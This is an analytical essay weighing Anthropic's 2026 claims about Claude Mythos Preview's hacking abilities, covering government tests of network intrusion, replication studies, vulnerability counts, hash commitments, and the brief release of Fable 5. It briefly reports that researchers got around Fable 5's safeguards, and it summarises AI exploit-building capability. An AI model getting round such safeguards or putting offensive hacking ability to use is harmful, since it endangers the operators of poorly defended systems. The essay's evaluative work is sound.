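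Withholding Mythos Preview seems to have cost Anthropic little, at least in the short run. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. The shortage of computing capacity also suggests a low cost, since computers used to serve Mythos Preview to the public would have been unavailable for anything else.

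The value of being believed may have been large. If the announcement raised Anthropic's $965 billion valuation by even 1%, the gain would have been nearly $10 billion. Two months of the company's revenue, at April's rate, came to about $5 billion, so a bluffing company in its position could have given up two months of sales and still profited.

But this leaves out customers who go elsewhere and never return. In November investors' offers valued Anthropic at up to seventeen times its annualised revenue, so a lasting loss of $1 billion in yearly sales might have taken about $17 billion off its value. Whether withholding a model is a strong signal therefore depends heavily on whether customers wait, and they probably will when no rival has anything comparable.

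Sceptics add that Anthropic could have set up the same partnerships quietly and let the British government's AI Security Institute publish its own assessment first. Giving up the publicity would have lowered V and made the decision much harder to explain as advertising. Graham in effect replied that silence would have defeated the purpose, because the security industry needed to know that such abilities "may come soon". He expected other companies to have similar models in six to 18 months. Both points are reasonable, since a company can issue a useful warning without a launch campaign, but perhaps not without attracting attention.

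### Other costly signals

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They distinguish four ways a government or company can make a message costly.

A company can tie its hands by making a public commitment that would be painful to break. Anthropic's original promise to pause was such a commitment, but the company later revised it, which suggests that breaking it was not painful enough. A company can also sink costs by spending money it will never recover. The $100 million of credits for Mythos Preview looks like a sunk cost, but it equalled about 29 hours of Anthropic's revenue at April's rate and also served as a sales promotion. The $4 million that Anthropic gave to open-source security organisations had less commercial use, but it was a far smaller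 sum.

Of the other two kinds, instalment costs continue for as long as the company keeps its word, as when it agrees to regular outside checks. Reducible costs come at the start, but the company can earn them back through its later conduct. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's example is investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret, which is expensive at first but may later produce a better product. For an AI company with plenty of cash, instalment costs are probably the most informative of the four, because a bluffing company can make one large gesture more easily than it can undergo years of inspection that may expose it.

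The report's example of restraint also involved Anthropic. The company had a working version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but held it back until after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The delay proved very expensive, because ChatGPT became the best-known AI product in the world. Anthropic also said little about the delay at the time, so it got hardly any publicity for it. That makes the 2022 decision better evidence of sincerity than the 2026 one. Toner was on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote the report, and Altman complained to her about its praise of a competitor.

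### How rivals respond

Axios updated its story on Mythos Preview to add that, according to an unnamed source, OpenAI was finalising a similar model and would also release it only to a small set of companies. Within days OpenAI made its own restricted release through an existing programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, so it had not invented restricted access in reply to Anthropic. But the early report was also useful to OpenAI, because customers and investors could see from it that Anthropic was not alone in developing such a model.

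Competition gives companies a reason to match such announcements. If the press treats "too dangerous to release" as a sign that a model is powerful, a company that sells its best model to everybody appears to have a weaker one. Once two companies restrict their models, the restriction no longer distinguishes either of them. OpenAI's speed is also hard to reconcile with Graham's forecast of six to 18 months. If OpenAI's model was truly comparable, Anthropic's lead was much shorter than Graham thought. Otherwise, OpenAI was using its rival's warning to advertise a weaker model.

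When a rival releases a model openly, a company that withholds its own loses more sales, because customers no longer have to wait. By the theory above, a company that still refuses to sell sends a stronger signal, but it is also less likely to keep refusing. Marcus's "scare, hype, release" is a fair description of the order of events in 2026, but the order alone can't show whether Anthropic is honest, because an honest company that needed two months to build safeguards would follow the same order.

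Rivals could in principle check one another's claims very well, since they have people with the right skills and their own models for comparison. But they also profit from belittling those claims, so Altman's remark about fear-based marketing is weak evidence. His concession that some of the safety concerns were real deserves more weight because it went against his interest.

Agreement between competitors is most informative when one of them loses by agreeing. Altman and Amodei both warned about AI in general in September 2026, when their companies were seeking money and wanted a say in future rules, so their agreement is weaker evidence of danger than it seems. It would have been stronger evidence if OpenAI had tested Mythos Preview and confirmed that it was more dangerous than any of OpenAI's own models, because OpenAI would have promoted a competitor's product and harmed its own business.

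## Whether the claims were true: Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Outsiders can only infer Anthropic's motives in April 2026, but they have since been able to test many of its claims about Mythos Preview, because most of those claims concerned software.

### What Anthropic claimed on 7 April

The main announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), rated the model "above all but the most skilled humans" at finding software flaws and building working attacks that use them. Anthropic wrote that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also said the model had found, without human guidance, nearly all of the vulnerabilities that the announcement described in detail.

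In the technical post *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best. Given a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, Opus 4.6 built a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. They also ran both models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash each could cause from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 got as far as level 3 once, while Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control over what the program does next, on ten targets. Anthropic engineers with no security training had also asked Mythos Preview for a working attack in the evening and had one by morning.

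Anthropic gave restricted access to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

### What outsiders could check that day

Maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic kept the details of nearly all of them secret. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". They published hash commitments for some of the secret findings. These would let them prove later that the documents had existed in April, without revealing their contents before then.

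Anthropic showcased three discoveries by the model, and programmers could read the fixes for each. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. The third was a group of flaws in Linux that together let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. OpenBSD has a reputation for security and FFmpeg is among the most heavily tested programs in the world, so these discoveries were good evidence that the model could find flaws that experts and automated tools had missed.

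Anthropic also chose these examples itself, and they were less alarming on a close reading. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to turn into an attack. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand that together cost nearly $20,000, and nobody could have known beforehand which would succeed. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, found it odd that Anthropic had identified only one discovery by its CVE number, the standard public identifier for a flaw.

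The claim about thousands of severe flaws depended on a sample of 198 reports that contractors hired by Anthropic had checked by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the remaining reports were equally accurate, they had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. But Anthropic sent the contractors the most severe findings first, so the sample was not random, and a reader in April could not know whether the remaining reports were as accurate.

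### The British government's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) carried out the first substantial check when it tested the model before deployment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

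The second kind of test used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to go from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

AISI had given the model access to the network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked defensive tools that companies often install, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once inside, but could not say how it would do against well-defended ones. On a second network, built to resemble an industrial plant, the model got stuck among the office computers and did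 not finish the attack.

The test may have understated the danger in one respect. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Results were still improving at that limit, and an attacker with more money could let the model continue.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete both networks. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the company network and 3 of 10 on the industrial one, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

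By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown similar hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that it had finished the company network in 2 of 10 attempts and had beaten Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 averaged about 22 steps. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. If they were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as 6 successes to 2 about one time in six, and a gap of 3 to 2 is no evidence of a difference.

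AISI's evaluation is the best early evidence that the announcement had substance, because AISI sells no models and published the failures along with the successes. The evaluation shows that the model was dangerous to a badly run network. It doesn't establish that the model was too dangerous to sell, because criminals can already break into such networks, and AISI did not measure how many more attacks would happen if anyone could rent a model to do it.

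### The same flaws and smaller models

Gary Marcus had objected that freely downloadable models could already do a fair amount of this work. As evidence, sceptics most often cite Stanislav Fort's experiment in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort works at AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws.

Fort extracted the code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised and asked eight small or cheap models to assess it for security problems. Six were free to download. All eight found the flaw that Anthropic had used in one of its most impressive demonstrations, in the operating system FreeBSD. The OpenBSD flaw was harder to find because it depends on how a computer compares very large numbers. One model identified the whole problem, another identified most of it, and a third rated the code secure.

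The task was easier than the one Mythos Preview had faced, because choosing where to look is a large part of finding a flaw. Anthropic had also divided up the work by starting a separate copy of the model on each promising file. But the model itself had judged which files were promising, and nobody had told it which function to read.

Showing a model only flawed code also doesn't test whether it can recognise sound code. After Fort published the results, a reader gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it reported a flaw anyway. Fort then ran every model three times on each version. Every model found the real flaw every time, but on the repaired code, the six models whose results Fort listed raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 runs, and only one was right every time.

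False alarms matter far more when a model has to search a whole program than when somebody has already isolated the right function. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and five are flawed. A model that flags all five, but also two-thirds of the sound ones, produces nearly 6,700 alarms that a person has to check to find the five.

Fort concedes that the experiment does not show that open models can find and exploit such flaws unaided. He argues that good supporting software can narrow the search beforehand and filter out false alarms afterwards, so the system around the model matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, but it has also used models from several companies to find more than 180 flaws that outsiders have confirmed.

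Aspen Digital describes a closer comparison by the security engineer Niels Provos, who reproduced some of Mythos Preview's findings using two commercially available models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and software that managed their work. This is better evidence than Fort's that the discoveries did not require a secret model. But reproducing a published finding is easier than making it, because the researcher knows there is something to find and can keep adjusting the system until it finds it.

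This work gave little evidence that other models could match Mythos Preview at building attacks. The Decoder noted that Mythos Preview might still be better at this, despite the two replication reports it covered. The models Fort tested could explain why the FreeBSD flaw was exploitable, but none found the method Mythos Preview had used to get past the main practical obstacle. Several proposed other methods, which Fort did not test. AISI found that the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable on its hacking tasks to Opus 4.5, which had been released five months earlier, but warned that this five-month gap could not predict how soon open models would match the jump in ability that Mythos Preview had made.

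### Exploiting flaws and finding them

The most careful review of the public evidence is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI assessed the claims about exploiting flaws and finding them separately, and reached a different verdict on each.

For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and drew a trend line through the scores of models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

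Epoch AI also explained why people had disagreed about whether GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5 in ability, while Glasswing's partners received a much stronger one. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several of the older tests, so those tests couldn't show how far apart they were.

Two harder tests appeared in May. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported the results for Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. In ExploitBench, written largely at Carnegie Mellon University, a model is given one of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and has to build an attack on it. Mythos Preview gained the highest level of control in 21 cases. No other model did so under the standard conditions, though one did in two cases with special software of its own. In ExploitGym,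 which has 898 flaws from a wider range of programs, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15.

ExploitBench answers another of Marcus's objections, that Anthropic had tested the model with a standard protective barrier turned off. ExploitBench kept the barrier on, and Mythos Preview got through it in more than half of the cases. However, the test's highest level amounts to control of one browser tab, well short of control of the computer. ExploitGym ran with such protections off by default. Anthropic supported the development of both tests and ran its own models on them, although ExploitBench's authors checked its results and transcripts.

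Marcus had also called the model only incrementally better than its predecessors, which now looks wrong for exploitation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, is closer to his view and wrote that the latest models were in line with long-term trends, not a sudden jump. But its example is a forecast for a test of ordinary programming, and models can improve steadily at programming while improving abruptly at attacks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task a model could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, a pace that newer models then exceeded.

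The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws published by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A far better model could explain the increase, but the organisations were also searching much harder, because Anthropic had just handed out its free credits and OpenAI was paying for a similar effort. An older model might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running it.

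To separate the two explanations, a researcher would give an old and a new model the same code and the same budget, then count the confirmed flaws each found. Epoch AI found no suitable public benchmark for this. It concluded that Mythos Preview and earlier models were all very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

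The security expert Bruce Schneier was blunter in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), calling the project "a fantastic PR move" and writing that it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview found flaws better than other models. The second claim goes further than the evidence. Anthropic has not shown that older models are worse at finding flaws on an equal budget, but nobody has shown that they are as good either. Schneier's other complaint, that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it, was fair.

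### What partners and maintainers found

Anthropic published its promised report early, on 22 May, again titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). About 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla thought the model was as good as elite human researchers, though the model had found no new kind of flaw.

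Partners know their own code, so they can judge well what a model finds in it. But Anthropic chose the partners and selected which of their results to quote. By October the total had grown to at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). No outsider can count them, because a company can fix its own software without announcing what was wrong.

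Maintainers of open-source software work in public and owe Anthropic less. The best-known account comes from Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, which many other programs use to transfer data. An analysis of curl with Mythos Preview listed five flaws as confirmed. After hours of checking, Stenberg's team accepted one, of low severity, and he wrote that he saw "no evidence" that the set-up found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools. Curl is a hard test because its code is among the most closely examined in the world and other AI tools had already checked it. His experience is evidence against the idea that the new model finds flaws no other tool can, but it is weak evidence about the thousands of less thoroughly searched projects.

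A later batch of reports was no better. In November, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had reviewed, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and the other nine were awaiting a decision.

Anthropic's April figures have held up worst on severity. The contractors had agreed exactly with 89% of the model's severity ratings. By 22 May, reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be both real and of high or critical severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) then compared the model's ratings with the maintainers' for the published findings that had both. The model had rated 91.5% of these findings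 high or critical, while the maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3%.

These samples differ, and a maintainer may have reasons to play down a flaw in their own program. But maintainers know whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in practice, and a contractor may not. Applying the May rate to the 6,202 open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical by then gives nearly 3,900, so the claim of "thousands" still holds if that rate also applies to the flaws nobody had reviewed.

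### How many flaws anyone has fixed

A fix is better evidence than a review, because a maintainer who accepts a report then has to do unpaid work. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its open-source findings and a ledger of the status of each one it has reported or plans to report. On 2 November the dashboard showed 37,966 candidate flaws.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, went through the ledger a week later. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 7,349 entries, 217 of them marked as fixed. Poireault breaks the other entries down into 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 193 it had yet to report, 1,654 duplicates, and 419 it had withdrawn.

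Garrity called the result a "staggering failure" because 217 of the 37,966 candidates, about 0.6%, were marked as fixed. But outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of those candidates, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Of the flaws Anthropic had reported, about 4% were marked as fixed.

Anthropic's own dashboard shows more fixes, 629 out of 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, explains that the dashboard includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, while Garrity counted only entries with the status "fixed". The choice greatly affects the trend. Garrity found just 15 new fixes between September and November, while the dashboard's count rose by 208, from 421 to 629.

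Garrity was also suspicious of Anthropic's "true positive rate", which had risen to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals were increasing. The definition explains most of this, because the rate is the share of reviewed candidates that the outside firms judged to be real flaws, including duplicates and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. It is therefore a reasonable measure of whether the flaws the model reports are real, but a poor measure of how many useful reports a maintainer receives. It also covers only the 17% of candidates that the firms had reviewed.

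Both critics have something to sell. VulnCheck ended its September article with an invitation to try its products, and KIberblick runs its own small AI search for flaws, with 120 findings, about 80% of them fixed. Anthropic's figures combine Mythos Preview's findings with those of other Claude models, which makes them harder to use for judging the April announcement.

Anthropic attributes the low number of fixes to a shortage of people. In May it said that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. It had written in April that professionals would check every report before a maintainer saw it, but by November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports (63%) had gone out without an independent check. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the scanning service Anthropic launched in October, which sends unreviewed reports to projects that opt in. Since 26 October,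 curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

Garrity also tracked 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. He took this to mean that the danger had been exaggerated. But most published flaws never attract an attack, and attackers would not get to use a flaw that defenders found and repaired first. The low number would therefore be expected whether Glasswing was working or the flaws were trivial.

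The counts are better evidence of how useful the project is than of whether the flaws exist. A real flaw may stay unfixed for months because a volunteer is busy. Outsiders should soon be able to judge more of the flaws, because Anthropic plans to move to a 30-day disclosure period for serious ones in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

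### The release of Fable 5

In its May report, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5. *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* (Harvey, 2026) describes it as the first Mythos-class model that ordinary users could try. The model came with safeguards meant to block dangerous uses.

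The release lasted three days. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the modestly stronger successor to Mythos Preview. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to ypyl's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The government lifted the order at the end of June, and Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reported that access would return from 1 July.

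Sceptics can read the release as proof that the danger was overstated, since a model of this kind was treated as too dangerous to sell in May but was on sale in June. Anthropic's answer to the government gives this reading some support. In April the company stressed how alarming it was that an AI could find flaws. In June, when it was losing customers because of that alarm, it stressed that other models could also find the flaws in question. Both statements can be true, since they were about different flaws, but each suited the company when it was made.

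The other reading is that the safeguards dealt with the danger. Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to sell models of this class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and that it would try those safeguards on a weaker model first. Releasing Fable 5 with safeguards is consistent with that plan. The timing weakens this reading, because Anthropic would have had to make inadequate safeguards adequate in under three weeks, or have had them nearly ready when it wrote that nobody had adequate ones.

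The absence of a catastrophe after the release is little evidence for either reading over the other, because it would be expected under both. OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 without such safeguards, which made that release a better test. To settle the matter, outsiders would need to test the model without its safeguards against defended networks, then measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards on the version for sale. The Amazon report shows that somebody got past the safeguards within days, but if Anthropic is right about the results, this did not give access to the model's full abilities.

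The government's order is weak evidence that the model was dangerous. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a new version of its own security model ten days later without a similar response, even though it scored 85.6% on the CyberGym test, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Epoch AI suspects that models have nearly reached the highest achievable score on that test, so the results don't show that the two models were equally capable, but they do suggest that something other than measured ability affected how officials treated the two companies.

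### How the April claims stand

| Claim of 7 April 2026 | Status | Evidence by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities | Partly confirmed | By 22 May reviewers had confirmed 1,094 open-source flaws as high or critical. The larger totals depend on extrapolation or on partners' unpublished counts. |
| Flaws in every major operating system and browser | Partly confirmed | Public records name flaws in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenBSD and Firefox. Anthropic's ledger does not cover proprietary systems such as Windows. |
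| A jump in building working attacks | Confirmed | Epoch AI put the model about seven months ahead of trend, and it led both of the new academic tests. |
| A jump in finding flaws | Unresolved | Discoveries rose sharply, but so did spending, and nobody has published a comparison on equal budgets. |
| Severity ratings that experts overwhelmingly share | Partly confirmed | Contractors agreed with 89% of the first 198 ratings. Later reviewers and maintainers rated many flaws lower. |
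| Access only for selected defenders | Confirmed | Mythos Preview stayed restricted. Fable 5, a related model with safeguards, went on general sale in June. |
| Too dangerous for general release without new safeguards | Unresolved | AISI showed a danger to weakly defended networks. No public test covers well-defended ones. |

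## How a company can let outsiders check a secret finding

When a company says it has found a software flaw but is keeping the details secret until the maintainers fix it, outsiders can't tell from the announcement alone whether the flaw is real. Several methods let them check part of the claim without helping attackers. How well these methods work depends on whether the evidence is a document, a calculation, a proof or a past event.

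### Sealing a document with a hash

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. The same file always gives the same code, and even a tiny change to the file gives a different one. A company can use this to commit itself to a secret document:

1. It writes up the finding in a file and computes the file's hash.
2. It publishes the hash and keeps the file secret.
3. Once the danger has passed, it publishes the file.
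4. Anyone can then compute the file's hash and compare it with the one published earlier.

Suppose the secret file contains the single word GATE. The company numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26 and starts a running total at zero. For each letter, it multiplies the total by 37, adds the letter's number and keeps only the last three digits. G gives 7. A gives 7 × 37 + 1 = 260. T gives 260 × 37 + 20 = 9,640, which leaves 640. E gives 640 × 37 + 5 = 23,685, which leaves 685. The company publishes 685. Months later it reveals the word GATE, and a reader who repeats the calculation also gets 685. If the company had claimed the original word was DATE, the reader would have got 726.

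A real hash has to be much longer, because with only 1,000 possible codes a cheat could soon find another word that gives 685. The hashes that Anthropic published with the Mythos Preview announcement in April 2026 come from a standard function called SHA-3-224, which has about 2.7 × 10^67 possible codes. Carlini and colleagues rely on it being infeasible to work backwards from such a code to the file. A dishonest company has an easier task, since it can prepare many files in advance and look for any two that share a hash, but even that would take about 5 × 10^33 attempts.

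The file must also be hard to guess. If it contained only the name of a program and the type of flaw, an attacker could hash every likely combination until one matched. A long technical report is safe from this, and a company can protect a short one by adding a string of random characters.

### What an opened commitment proves

The April post contained 15 hashes, covering, among other things, two attacks on web browsers, a way past a smartphone's lock screen, and flaws in three cryptography libraries. When Anthropic publishes the file behind a hash, readers can confirm that the same file existed when the hash was posted. This rules out the possibility that the company announced discoveries it had not yet made.

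Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a commitment proves nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty". Readers can't tell whether a flaw is real until the company releases the file, and even then somebody has to judge how serious it is.

A company can also choose which sealed reports to open. Suppose it seals 100 reports, of which 40 describe real flaws, and opens only those 40. Every opened report will be correct, and a reader who forgets the other 60 will think the company is never wrong. To prevent this, outsiders need a complete list of the sealed reports and a date by which the company must open each one. They can then count any overdue report against the company.

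The public ledger that Anthropic started in May partly lets outsiders check its secret findings. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry shows only a hash and a date until the maintainer has heard about the flaw. Anthropic then adds the flaw's status and severity ratings, and names the project when the period for keeping the flaw secret ends. The company says it never removes a hash. The sealed file includes instructions for reproducing the flaw and the severity ratings at the time of sealing, so if Anthropic overrates a trivial flaw, it can't later claim that it rated the flaw trivial from the start.

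The dates on the ledger are less reliable. They come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic warns that they can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. A hash proves only that the file existed by the time someone outside the company saw the hash. The April hashes are better evidence of timing because they appeared in a widely read announcement.

Withdrawn entries are another weakness. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before opening it, the public sees the hash and the date but no reason. The finding may have been a false alarm or an already known flaw, or somebody may have edited the file, which changes its hash. By VulnCheck's count, withdrawn and duplicate entries made up 28% of the ledger on 2 November, and outsiders can't tell how many of them were mistakes. The ledger also leaves out about four in five of the candidate flaws.

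### How many commitments Anthropic has opened

Anthropic made two different promises about when it would reveal the details behind the 15 April commitments. In the main announcement, it said it would do so "after a fix is in place", but a flaw might never be fixed if a maintainer ignored the report. Carlini and colleagues set a deadline of 135 days after Anthropic reported the flaw to the software's maintainers, so the details of any flaw reported by 7 April were due by 20 August.

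On 17 July, all 15 were still unopened. This broke a promise only if Anthropic had reported some of the flaws before 4 March. It is unclear whether Anthropic has opened any since the August deadline, because neither its dashboard nor VulnCheck's counts cover these 15.

Some of the flaws have probably become public anyway. In April Anthropic described a flaw in an unnamed virtual machine monitor, a program that keeps a cloud company's customers separate when they share a computer. Its November dashboard lists a flaw in Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor, that fits the description. But outsiders would need the original file to confirm that the two flaws are the same. Opening the ledger's entry for Firecracker would not open the April commitment, because the ledger uses a different hash function.

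Anthropic doesn't publish how many entries in its ledger have been opened. The closest substitute is the number marked as fixed, since Garrity could see which projects those entries concerned. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reports 27 fixed entries in June. Ten others were still sealed after Anthropic's 90-day deadline, and 168 more were due within a month. Garrity counted 202 fixed entries by early September, and there were 217 by 2 November.

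These numbers suggest that Anthropic opened roughly 15% of the entries on time, or 202 fixed entries out of 1,349 that were due. It had reported 1,596 flaws by late May, so the 90-day period for all of them had ended by the end of August. The 1,349 assumes that all 247 entries withdrawn or marked as duplicates by September came from this group. The true share could be higher if Anthropic also opened entries for unfixed flaws, or lower if some of the 202 came from later reports.

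Anthropic could reply that its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows more time, though Garrity found the rules hard to reconcile. Anthropic aims to share details after 90 days or when a fix comes out, whichever is earlier, but elsewhere in the document it states that it generally waits 45 days after a fix before publishing the full technical details. It can also grant a maintainer 14 more days, or change a deadline in extenuating circumstances.

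A more generous estimate counts only flaws that maintainers had already fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 of these in early September, and the 45-day wait had ended for all of them by late October. The ledger had 217 fixed entries in November, so Anthropic had apparently opened about half of the 421.

A commitment is much stronger evidence if someone other than the company decides whether to extend the deadline for opening it. A delay does not show that the flaw was imaginary, and keeping an unfixed flaw secret may well be the responsible choice, but a company with nothing to reveal would also ask for more time.

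### Results that anyone can rerun

Some findings don't help attackers, so a company can publish everything at once. In October 2026 Anthropic published such a finding about elliptic curves, mathematical objects used in much of the internet's encryption.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied several curves for a standard adopted in 2000. Each came with a "seed", a long number from which anyone could recalculate part of the curve's formula. The seeds were meant to show that nobody had designed the curves by hand, but the NSA did not explain where the seeds came from. Some people suspected the agency had kept trying seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about. If one curve in a million had such a weakness, the agency would have needed about a million attempts to find one.

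In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a $12,288 bounty for the origin of the NIST elliptic curve seeds. People searching for it had followed an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found the real source in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Valsorda reproduced the result himself and reported it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

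A match of this kind is almost impossible to fake. Each seed is 160 binary digits long, so there are 2^160 possible seeds. If the clock could have started the generator in 2^32 ways, or about four billion, the chance that any of them would produce a particular seed by luck is 2^32/2^160, or about 3 in 10^39. A reader who reruns the generator and gets the published seeds doesn't need to trust Anthropic or Valsorda.

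The result makes a secret weakness much less plausible, though the NSA could in principle have tried many starting times. Rerunning the generator also can't show whether the model needed less than half an hour or how much help it had. Those claims are about what happened inside Anthropic, and they are the ones that advertise the model.

Outsiders can also easily check an attack on an encryption method if they can run it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that Mythos Preview found, one on HAWK and one on a weakened version of AES. HAWK is a proposed digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. The model reduced the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic published a program that carries out the attack. It had told HAWK's designers in June, the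 month before publication, so the people best placed to find a mistake had some time to look for one. HAWK was still a candidate for a standard, so publishing the attack endangered nobody's data.

AES is the most widely used cipher of its kind, and the attack works on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack but still needs 2^105 chosen messages encrypted with the same key, so nobody can run it. The model found the improvement in about a week. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not experts in cryptography, then spent nearly a month checking the mathematics before they were confident that it was right. An outsider who wanted to be equally sure would have to repeat much of that work.

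### Proofs that a computer checks

Anthropic avoided most of this delay with its next results, which it published in four papers on 30 November 2026. They present Claude's work on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. The Record reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the experts didn't have to spend a month searching for a gap in the argument.

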